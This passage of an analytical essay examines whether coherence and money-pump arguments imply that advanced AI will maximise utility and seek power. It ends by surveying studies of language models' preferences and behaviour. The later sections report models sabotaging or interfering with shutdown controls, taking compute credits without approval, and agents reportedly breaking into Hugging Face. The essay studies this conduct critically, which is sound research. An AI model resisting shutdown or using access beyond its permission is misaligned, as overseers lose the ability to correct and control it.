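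Thornley proposes a rule that blocks it: never choose something strictly worse than an option you have already turned down. When you traded the egg for the album, you turned down A. A− is strictly worse than A, so you refuse the second trade and keep the album. Refusing doesn't go against your preferences, because you don't prefer A− to the album.

He also proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, given three assumptions: its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. The rule would force it to act against its preferences if it excluded Y for being worse than X and left only Z, which is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, and an agent that foresaw having only options worse than X would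 not have turned X down.

An agent that doesn't know what is coming can still end up with less than it could have had, but Thornley attributes this to its ignorance rather than its preferences. An agent with complete preferences can lose out in the same way. It might turn down A because it expects to choose later between something better than A and something slightly worse, then find that its only options are something slightly worse and something worse still.

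A commenter found that following the rule leads to bad choices after a gamble has been resolved. Suppose you turn down £50 for a ticket with an even chance of winning £200, and the ticket loses. Someone then offers you £40. Under the rule, you would have to refuse, because £40 is worse than the £50 you turned down. Thornley agreed, and limited the rule to cases in which no gamble has been resolved in the meantime.

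An agent that has gaps and follows the amended rule is a counterexample to the first premise of the coherence argument. It isn't an expected utility maximiser, and a money pump aimed at its gaps will not make it pursue a dominated strategy.

### Does the definition matter?

Several commenters complained that Thornley had defined coherence theorems so narrowly that there couldn't be any. One said that, by the same reasoning, there are no voting impossibility theorems, because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley answered that people may use the term however they like, but that on any definition, either the argument's first premise is false or it doesn't support the conclusion. He is right about the argument, though his title makes the complaint understandable.

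We can prove theorems about exploitation. Suppose an agent names a price, positive or negative, for exchanging any option for any other. If nobody can make money by leading it around a loop of exchanges, then its preferences contain no cycles. But this result rules out only cycles, and it assumes completeness, because an agent that can price every exchange has no gaps in its preferences.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whose essay on coherence Thornley had criticised, tried to supply the missing theorem in the comments. He proposed charging a penny per trade to any agent with cyclic preferences. If an agent had a gap in its preferences between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, since the agent would have no reason to object. He relied on the complete class theorem for the rest of the argument. Thornley replied that an agent following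 his own rule would refuse the harmful swaps, and that Yudkowsky had confused acyclic preferences with transitive ones.

Other commenters then looked for money pumps against agents that violate the rest of Transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Starting with C, it pays a dollar to trade C for B and another to trade B for A, then accepts a dollar to trade A back for C. This leaves it a dollar poorer. Thornley conceded the point. If there is a gap between A and C instead, the agent might first choose C over A, then pay a penny to trade C for B and another to trade B for A. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would realise that choosing C meant getting A for two pence, and would choose A at the start.

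The commenter pointed out that such an agent would pay a penny for A at the start to avoid the later offers. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but it isn't a dominated strategy. He also said he had become less convinced that one can assume foresight when predicting what advanced AI systems will do. Without foresight, the money pump seems to work, so there may be some reason to expect such systems to have transitive preferences. His proof about the rule for gaps also relies on foresight, and on transitive strict preferences.

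Yudkowsky also compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything, and asked for a concrete example of something powerful. Thornley answered that you can treat a rock as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. Another commenter described an agent that wants apples and bananas and so, unlike the rock, has plenty to trade for. It follows Thornley's rule, and it prefers one basket to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit and more of at least one.

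### Should past options count?

Gustafsson has a stronger money pump for Completeness, which is supposed to compel the agent to pay. In terms of the egg and the album, you start with the egg and receive up to four offers, which stop when you accept one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If you refuse all four offers, you keep the egg for nothing. Suppose that a price difference of a dollar or two wouldn't make you prefer either the egg or the album to the other. At the fourth offer, you might then accept or refuse. Gustafsson argues that you should therefore accept the third, because refusing it could leave you with the album and a dollar less, and couldn't lead to anything you prefer to the album. This means that at the second offer you are choosing between the egg for $2 and the album, and you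 might take either. By the same reasoning, you should accept the first offer, because refusing it could lead you to pay $2 for the egg. So you pay a dollar for an egg you already had.

The argument relies on a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says it is rational to consider only the options you can still reach. He regards an option you have given up as a sunk cost. An agent that follows Thornley's rule, however, takes past options into account. After refusing to pay $1, it won't pay $2, and after refusing the album, it won't take the album and lose a dollar. The precautions are unnecessary, and the agent can keep the egg.

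The rule differs from the sunk-cost fallacy because it uses the past only to decide between options when the agent's preferences don't. Someone who finishes a bad meal because they have paid for it lets the past override their preferences. One commenter on Thornley's essay thought that Gustafsson's precautions treat a gap as a tie. If you can't compare apples with bananas, a tiny risk of ending up with a slightly worse banana doesn't make a good banana better than an apple.

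Gustafsson could still be right that rationality requires an agent to ignore the past, and therefore to have complete preferences, but this would not be enough for the coherence argument. His conclusion is about what is rational, and he says it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to face a money pump, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck. The coherence argument predicts what machines will do, so Thornley notes that it needs the premise that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have passed up. He thinks this is doubtful, since an agent that remembers those options can protect itself without acting against its preferences. If Gustafsson is right, such an agent is irrational, but it still won't lose money to a money pump.

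### Would an agent fill in its own gaps?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps has an incentive to get rid of them. Their example is John and David, who have to share a pizza and value three of the toppings as follows:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each can veto a swap. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two.

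Suppose that on 30 evenings John and David have mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, and on 60 evenings they have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes every swap of the first kind and David every swap of the second, so they make none. If both stopped using their vetoes, John would do much better, but David's total would stay at 210. So they agree that John will let every swap of the first kind through, and David will let the second kind through only half the time, at random. They now have 60 evenings of anchovy, as before, and 30 of pepperoni instead of 30 of mushroom. John's total rises from 120 to 150 and David's from 210 to 240.

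Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a deal is available whenever preferences have gaps of this sort, and that making these deals turns the agent into a utility maximiser. They call the argument intuitive rather than fully rigorous, and note that it may fail if John and David disagree about which offers are likely.

Thornley replied in the comments that the loss comes from the veto, which is only one way to choose when there are gaps in preferences. He suggested the Caprice Rule instead. An agent following this rule rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every one of its utility functions and better by at least one, then chooses freely among the rest. If John and David could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they would see that they could get pepperoni and would not settle for mushroom, so they wouldn't need a deal.

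If John and David planned for all 90 evenings at once, the Caprice Rule would rule out refusing every swap. It would allow only the plans that always accept at least one of the two kinds of swap. Each of these plans is the best one under some fixed weighting of John's tastes against David's, so the pair acts like a utility maximiser while the plan lasts. But the weighting isn't fixed beforehand, and the pair could use a different one for the next set of evenings. A commenter on Thornley's earlier essay had similarly described an agent with gaps in its preferences as rolling a die to pick a utility function before each game.

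Charlie Steiner raised another worry there, that an agent that sticks to its past choices will eventually look as if it has complete preferences. Thornley partly agrees. Once the agent has chosen A over B, it has to act as if it prefers A to anything worse than B, but it can still have a gap between A and a slightly improved B. The gaps would disappear from its behaviour after a wide enough range of choices, though this could take a very long time or never happen.

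Wentworth objected that real agents don't know which trades they will be able to make, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley answered that the agent can use probabilities. If there is an even chance that someone will later offer pepperoni for anchovy, the agent can treat accepting the anchovy as a lottery and compare that with keeping the mushroom. Sami Petersen has since formalised this idea without limiting the size or complexity of the decision tree. In his model, an agent with incomplete preferences chooses between whole plans, and no other plan was predictably better by its own values, given what it knew. This holds even if the agent's beliefs about the world are wrong, and it gives the agent no reason to commit to complete preferences in advance.

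Wentworth and Lorell's argument is more convincing when something other than the agent, such as a designer, evolution or a training algorithm, shapes the agent's choices according to where they lead. Thornley accepts that training could fill in the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences, but only if it presents some situations more often than others. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B. Half the time, choosing B leads to an improved A, and the other half, choosing A leads to an improved B. A short-sighted agent then misses the improved option half the time, whichever choice it commits to. If the first situation comes up 60% of the time, always choosing B reduces this to 40%, while an agent with foresight could get the improved option every time. Whether training fills in the gaps therefore depends on the training rather than on a theorem about rational agents.

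### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Thornley's agent avoids money pumps without maximising expected utility. Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, argues that advanced systems might not avoid all money pumps, which casts doubt on the second premise too. The case for that premise is that developers, markets and AI systems themselves will put great effort into making AI competent, and being exploitable is a kind of incompetence.

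Companies are also under pressure to be competent, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even though none of its members has cyclic preferences. Presumably few people are in a position to exploit this, or majority voting has benefits that make up for it. An automated system with cyclic preferences that traded with strangers all day would be at greater risk of exploitation, because a board meets only occasionally and its members can notice that they are going around in circles.

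Bales thinks that agents gain less from closing off money pumps than one might expect. To use a money pump, someone must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to offer. If the exploitable preferences involve a rare mineral, for example, they need some of that mineral. Bostrom made a similar point about agents that never expect to meet a clever bookmaker. Someone who wanted to exploit a machine could instead lie to it or threaten it, which would work just as well on a perfect expected utility maximiser.

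Making preferences consistent also has drawbacks. The effort could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets. Exactly maximising expected utility is computationally intractable for an agent with a detailed enough model of the world, though the agent may be able to approximate it. A system with cyclic preferences may also have reasons not to build a successor without them. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor might prefer A to C and pay to swap C for A, which the original system would regard as paying to make things worse.

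Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He allows for a weaker prediction, that the pressure to be competent will push AI systems to behave more like expected utility maximisers, especially in situations they often meet where someone is likely to exploit them. How close they get would depend on how they are built and who they deal with.

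## If behaviour fits a utility function, what follows?

Suppose we can represent every sufficiently advanced AI system as an expected utility maximiser. Omohundro concluded that such a system would resist shutdown and gather resources. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem puts no limits on the utilities or on what counts as an outcome. For a vacuum cleaner, an outcome could be the room it ends up in, or everything that happens from the moment someone switches it on. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that if outcomes are whole histories of the world, then any behaviour maximises some utility function, so we can't predict anything from the representation alone.

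### A utility function for twitching

Shah's example is a robot that does nothing but twitch. Suppose its battery lasts three steps, and at any step it could plug itself in instead. Suppose also that a utility function assigns 1 to the history in which the robot twitches three times and then runs flat, and 0 to every other history. The robot gets 1, the maximum, so it perfectly maximises this function.

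The same trick works for any policy. The utility function assigns 1 to a history if every action in it is the one the policy specifies, given what had happened before it, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, even if chance affects what happens in the world.

A robot whose goal was to twitch as many times as possible would behave differently. Suppose one step at the charger gives it enough power for ten more steps. It could twitch twice, charge, and twitch another ten times, making 12 twitches instead of 3. It would have a reason to plug itself in and, like Omohundro's chess-playing robot, to stop anyone from unplugging it. The other robot doesn't go to the charger, even though it also maximises a utility function.

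A commenter suggested that Shah's robot might also gather resources so that it could keep twitching. Shah answered that the robot isn't trying to keep twitching. If it breaks down, we can say it was maximising a function that assigned a utility of 1 to breaking down at that exact moment.

If outcomes are histories, we also cannot catch an agent trading in circles. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. The traveller ends up poorer and back at the start, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted to visit Paris briefly and then come home. Omohundro's traveller, who drives in circles between three cities, might likewise enjoy the drive.

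Shah thinks of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a way of summarising choices. An agent facing 1,000 possible outcomes has 499,500 pairs to choose between, and infinitely many lotteries. If its preferences satisfy the axioms, 1,000 numbers are enough to describe all its choices, but they can be any numbers. He also considers a world without chance, where the theorem requires little more than transitive preferences. A superintelligent machine would presumably be just as dangerous there, and it would be very odd if the danger followed from transitivity.

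Shah disputes the common claim that maximising even a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic, arguing that it depends on the error. If a function that gives 1 to good histories and 0 to the rest mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe, maximising it would at worst leave him with a sore toe. The worry makes more sense for a function that gets an important concept wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences are real.

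Shah did not mean any of this to show that AI is safe. He thought people probably would build goal-directed systems, meaning roughly ones whose behaviour looks aimed at achieving something. But he claimed that this is a prediction about people and machines, which no theorem about rational choice can establish.

### Describing a goal and having one

An agent's behaviour may fit a utility function even if nothing inside the agent represents that function. Shah's robot could be a random number generator wired to some motors. A typical chess program, by contrast, scores positions and searches for moves that lead to high-scoring ones. Shah expects a system that explicitly represents a utility function and maximises it to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple for a machine to represent it. But the representation theorems establish only that an agent acts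 as if it had such a function.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez suggests a test that falls between these two ideas, under which a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximiser. A program that prints "twitch" over and over would predict the twitching robot. A program that models the whole world and works out which action maximises the robot's utility function would be much longer and no more accurate. With a chess program, it is usually easier to predict its moves by asking which would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

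Shah objected that many of his relatives can best predict a laptop by treating it as pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Fernandez had partly anticipated this by also offering a version of the test that depends on the length of the shortest predictive program, not on what a particular person finds convenient. Another commenter found the test unhelpful for judging a proposed design, because checking whether the maximiser description predicts a system well requires working out how the system behaves, and by then one may already know whether it is dangerous. Fernandez gives a reason to expect a system that passes the test to seek computing power and avoid being turned off. But he left it to another essay to argue that most systems more intelligent than us would pass.

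Looking inside a system may not show whether it has goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines attempts to detect goals from behaviour and from a model's internal states, finds problems with both, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with bad goals may behave well because good behaviour is useful to it. Two systems could therefore fit the same utility function in every test and still act differently later.

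### When only the final state counts

Wentworth and Lorell (2024) reply in *A simple toy coherence theorem* that coherence is about whether a system maximises utility over something specific, rather than over anything at all. For their theorem, they choose the final state of the world.

The setting is a deterministic Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the next state. The process ends at a fixed time T. Each final state has a utility, and the agent receives no utility before T. If all the final states have the same utility, every policy is optimal, so that case is trivial. The theorem is that some policies are not optimal for any assignment that gives at least two final states different utilities.

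Suppose a house has a hall, a kitchen and a bedroom, and a robot can move from any room to any other in one step, or stay where it is. The twitching robot always stays put. If it starts in the hall, it ends there, although it could have ended in the kitchen or the bedroom. So if this policy is optimal, the hall must be at least as good as either of them. The same reasoning applies when it starts in the kitchen or the bedroom, so all three rooms must have the same utility. The twitching robot maximises a function over histories, but it doesn't maximise any non-trivial function over final rooms.

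The general proof works backwards from the end. Let V(S, t) be the highest final utility that the agent can still reach from state S at time t. Then

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1),

where the maximum is over the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step. Suppose there are two states from which the agent could go to either A or B. The policy goes to A from one of them and to B from the other. Going to A is optimal only if V(A) is at least V(B), and going to B is optimal only if V(B) is at least V(A), so the two must be equal. The final state that the policy reaches from A must then have the same utility as the one it reaches from B. If equalities like this link all the final states together, only the trivial assignment is left. If they don't, Wentworth and Lorell show that the policy is optimal for some unequal utilities.

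This proof doesn't involve trades or anyone trying to exploit the agent. It also extends to agents that are only approximately optimal, whose linked utilities must be close instead of equal. However, it assumes utilities over outcomes, which the coherence argument was supposed to derive from preferences.

The theorem constrains the robot's behaviour only weakly in this house. With one move left, there are 27 possible policies, since the robot can go to any of three rooms from each of three rooms. The theorem excludes only the six that lead from the three rooms to three different rooms. Each of the other 21 leaves at least one room unused, so it is optimal if that room has utility 0 and the others have 1. Earlier moves don't matter, because the robot can still reach every room at the last step, even after wandering for a thousand steps. The theorem constrains earlier behaviour only where mistakes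 are harder to undo. To apply it, we also have to know what the robot would do from every room. If we had only seen it sit in the hall, we could suppose that the hall had the highest utility.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the result depends on the agent receiving nothing before the end. If the robot could earn a point for each step on which it stays put, staying put would be optimal again. In the comments on *A simple toy coherence theorem*, Steve Byrnes pointed out another way to make the result trivial. Suppose the agent always starts in the same place and no two routes lead to the same state. Then whatever the agent does is the only way to reach the state it ends up in, so any behaviour can be explained by supposing that it wanted that state. One of the theorem's authors replied that this was "technically correct".

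Another commenter imagined a building with two prize rooms. An agent's policy is to go to room A if it enters by the front door and to room B if it enters by the side door, though it could reach either room from either door. The theorem then implies that the rooms have equal utility. But if the state includes which door the agent used, there are four final states instead of two. The utility function can then rank room A above room B when the agent used the front door, and B above A when it used the side door. Ofer's log of button presses had a similar effect on the power-seeking theorem.

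Byrnes thought that in the real world, many different routes lead to the same result, as far as anyone can measure. If you care only about what a ledger contains on 1 January 2050, you can do whatever you like for 25 years and then hack into the ledger. If nobody could alter the ledger, he would say that you really cared about the history it records.

So the theorem answers Shah only if the agent cares about how things turn out and not about how they got there. A commenter asked why a superintelligence should be expected to be like that. One author replied that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave as though it were maximising a utility function over things far away from it. That premise is plausible for useful machines, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. The commenter also thought it was still a big step from having some long-term preferences about a resource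 to being a "hardcore optimizer" of it.

### Is anyone ever in the same state twice?

Five years earlier, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) had questioned whether coherence makes sense for observed behaviour. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent has preferences between mutually exclusive outcomes at a single moment. Behaviour happens over time, and we never see the agent get one outcome and then go back and choose another. Before we can call behaviour coherent, we need to decide what the outcomes are. If they are histories, no behaviour is incoherent, as Shah said. The obvious alternative is to use states of the world at single moments.

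But many reasonable goals are not about snapshots. Ngo imagines wanting to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. There might be no snapshot that shows whether this has happened, since the records could be lost or false. Shah's example is someone who wants to play a whole song, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Most people also care somewhat about keeping promises or not lying, whatever the results.

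One of the toy theorem's authors said it could be extended to agents that receive utility at a few moments with long gaps in between. That might cover a writer who wants people to read the book in as many years as possible, but not Ngo's writer, who wants it to be read every year without exception. For Ngo's writer, the value of a reader this year depends on whether there is one in all the other years.

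Ngo's other objection is that nobody returns to exactly the same state. By the end of a round trip like the one Omohundro described, the traveller is slightly older and has new memories. So even if the traveller's preferences are over snapshots, the trip doesn't prove that they are inconsistent.

In ordinary life we ignore such differences. If you refuse an ice cream and then accept the same offer a second later, Ngo would take this as evidence of incoherent preferences, even though you now remember refusing. But no theorem rules out an agent that cares a great deal about a memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television. To predict that an AI system won't cycle through the same states, we have to assume that it groups states together roughly as people do. The toy theorem also depends on a grouping, because whoever builds the model decides which states count as the same.

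Ngo recommended no longer using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talking about goal-directedness instead, because that term is openly subjective. He later added a note saying he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the general argument.

### Pressure towards having goals

Grace accepts that every behaviour fits some utility function, but doesn't think this makes coherence arguments irrelevant. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

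1. An argument can make some behaviours more likely without making any behaviour impossible.
2. Whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on those an observer could invent to excuse its behaviour.
3. An agent whose actual preferences conflict will waste things it values. This gives the agent a reason to change itself and gives its makers a reason to change it, and it may also lose out to more coherent competitors.
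4. Such changes will usually leave the agent wanting much the same things as before, but pursuing them with less waste.
5. Pressure to become coherent is therefore also pressure to become more goal-directed.

Grace uses an example of two parked cars, with a couple in each, to show that identical behaviour can come from different preferences. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other have their way. We expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off. A twitching robot with conflicting urges might likewise change once it noticed the conflict, even though its twitching already maximised some utility function over histories.

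Another of her examples is an assistant that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that you will go only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week for a worse membership than you had for $5. Perhaps the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases, but if it just wants you to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently each time it compares them, it has a reason to change.

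Her fourth step is a guess about which changes are likely. Suppose an agent is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. Grace thinks it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve blue balls than to start wanting to ride a dolphin, or to want one particular sequence of purchases for its own sake. Once it has a fixed price, it will stop working against itself. Until then, it is like two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat, and so don't get as far in any direction as either would alone.

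The argument can support a claim about the direction of the pressure, but not about its size. The gym mistake costs $52 a year, and whether anyone fixes it depends on who notices and how much work it would take. Grace points out that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by her, lists what would have to be true for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its preferences, the likely losses must be large enough for it to bother, and it must treat those losses as a reason to change. An agent that has paid to trade its way back to where it started could instead conclude that losing the money was fine, since it approved of every trade. The pressure might act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant", and an agent with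 no preferences may be under none at all.

In a comment on Grace's essay, Ngo doubted that anyone knows what the actual preferences in her second step are. He compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and they are obviously related to real health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress. He noticed that Grace falls back on behaviour to say what counts as a preference, which brings back Shah's problem. Her two couples are persuasive partly because we already know what it means for a person to want to swim.

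Shah disagreed with Grace less than it had first seemed. He agreed that the pressure towards coherence might move a system from weakly having goals to pursuing them more strongly. He had been arguing against the claim that anything intelligent must have goals. Grace replied that she had always taken the coherence arguments to apply only to systems that already had some goals, and suggested a clearer title for his essay. Neither claimed to know how strong the pressure is.

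### What the training rewards

Goals might instead come from whatever process produces the system. *Agency and Coherence* describes a hypothetical population of replicators with random reflexes, which change one kind of situation into another. Most sets of reflexes are inconsistent, and some replicators turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. If going round this cycle takes energy that a replicator could have used to copy itself, natural selection will tend to eliminate that replicator, even if it doesn't notice the inconsistency. But selection has this effect only because it depends on a result, the number of copies, and not on the history that led to it.

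A commenter on Shah's essay made the same argument about reinforcement learning. Almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will penalise strategies that go in circles, so training would eliminate a strong preference for circular histories. The commenter cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commenter argued that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this.

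Another commenter replied that this argument has two parts, and that Shah had objected only to leaving one of them out. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power. Training that grades outcomes is a good reason to believe the first part, and the commenter did expect powerful AI systems to care almost entirely about outcomes. But that reason depends on how people train AI systems, so it might not hold if they trained them differently.

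Developers can also grade a system's actions along the way. One contributor to the debate describes a trading program that gets 1 point for making the trade a pure profit-seeker would make, provided that trade is legal. If the profit-seeker would break the law, the program gets its point for not trading. The program would still be an expected utility maximiser, and it would make as much money as the profit-seeker whenever the most profitable trades were legal.

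## What has the behaviour of real AI systems shown?

Language models can state preferences and work for days without supervision, so researchers can now compare the arguments about goals and power with what real systems do. This evidence may support a conclusion without supporting the argument people gave for it. For example, if a model's choices fit a utility function, that agrees with the conclusion of the coherence argument. It supports the argument itself only if the model became consistent because inconsistent choices were leaving it worse off.

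### Do models' choices fit a utility function?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They showed 23 language models pairs of these descriptions and asked which event the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". Because a model's answers can vary, they repeated each question and swapped the order of the options.

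They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has mean 1, y has mean 0, and each has variance 0.5, then x wins about 84% of the time.

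Shah's trick of fitting a utility function to any behaviour doesn't work here, because Mazeika and colleagues fixed the 500 outcomes in advance. The outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the researchers tested the fitted utilities on choices they had not used for fitting. The utilities predicted those choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. The utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

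Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models have more complete preferences, but they measured decisiveness, which Completeness doesn't require. Suppose a model has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, and always answers "A", whichever option is labelled A. Averaged over both orders, its answers split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues treat such splits as indifference, and their predictions improve when they do, but a gap would produce the same split. Thornley's test of adding a dollar to the egg could distinguish a gap from indifference. A good overall fit can't, because if the album's bell curve is wide enough, the album will beat each of the egg and the egg with a dollar about half the time, just as it would if there were a gap.

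Other researchers have let models decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the extra answers "equal preference" and "depends". When asked for their stated preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) examined the most widely quoted result in *Utility Engineering*, that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, ratings of lives in different countries formed a hierarchy. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, they were much more uniform. The paper concludes that such answers result largely from how researchers ask the question.

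This criticism doesn't show that the forced choices are random, because random choices could not predict other choices. Someone who calls two job candidates equally good may still lean towards one if they have to pick. But a preference that disappears when a model is offered a neutral option may have little influence on what the model does when nobody asks it to choose.

Later work found this kind of difference between models' choices and their behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. It then used the rankings in experiments on behaviour and reported a gap between the models' utilities and their actions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites two more studies from the same year. Yamin and colleagues found only moderate consistency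 in the preferences models reveal through their behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that different models state nearly the same values but often don't act on them.

There is good evidence that large models answer questions about outcomes consistently, but much less that they act as though they were maximising the utilities behind those answers. There is also little sign that they became consistent in the way the coherence argument describes. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different companies' models grow more alike as the models grow more capable, and they suspect this is because the models learn from overlapping text. Most people who write about illness would rather be well, and a model could learn that preference by predicting their words. It would not need anyone to run a money pump on it or, as in Grace's argument, to notice its own losses.

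### Systematic errors and random ones

An agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far models' errors have this character. They divide error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of a system's total error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A system that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but its average answer is right, so all of the error comes from variance. Coherence in this sense is different from having consistent preferences, which is also called coherence.

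They used versions of this measure suited to multiple-choice questions and software repairs, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Errors were more random on questions that took more reasoning. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors varied much more.

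The effect of size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were more random or about the same, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (random error), which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers predict that advanced systems will more often cause something like industrial accidents than steadily pursue a goal nobody intended.

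However, incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while behaviour becomes less random. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 3, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, although variance is a third of what it was. The tasks also had right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that bias would come to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. They also found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent that can check and repeat its work may therefore be steadier than these results suggest, though it can't undo some actions and try again, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

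The study does provide evidence against one assumption in the theorems, that a capable agent reliably does whatever is best for its goal. A robot vacuum cleaner whose goal favours staying on might still bump into its off switch. But an agent can be dangerous without being perfectly reliable, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't depend on perfect reliability.

### Shutdown and shortcuts under controlled conditions

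Models' stated preferences about power are mixed. Mazeika and colleagues scored the outcomes in their study by how much power each would give an AI. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, with some exceptions. Models moderately favoured non-coercive power, regardless of their size. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which someone had reversed their preferences, as we would expect from Bostrom's list of convergent means. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

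Model behaviour can be hard to interpret. Some early studies reported that models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of simple maths problems. Later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions, since a model told both to finish the problems and to allow shutdown might reasonably put finishing first.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to remove that ambiguity. They gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent has to submit some analyses before its virtual machine shuts down. It can ask for an extension or interfere with the shutdown controls. In another, a team is running out of money for computing, and the agent can either cut back and request more or take credits from another team without approval. Each task had eight versions. Some made the rules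 vaguer or the stakes higher, two permitted the shortcut, and one blocked the official procedure so that only the shortcut would work. Each model attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and the other eight models took it in about 2% of their runs. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official procedure was blocked, but telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

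That rise fits the core of the informal argument for instrumental convergence, that models sometimes break rules because doing so is useful. It isn't conclusive, because Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded what the models did but not why. The low overall rate is evidence against applying an orbit count directly to these models. If the models had goals typical of an orbit and pursued them competently, they should have kept the machine running far more often. But developers train them to follow instructions, so nobody should have expected their goals to be typical.

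### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

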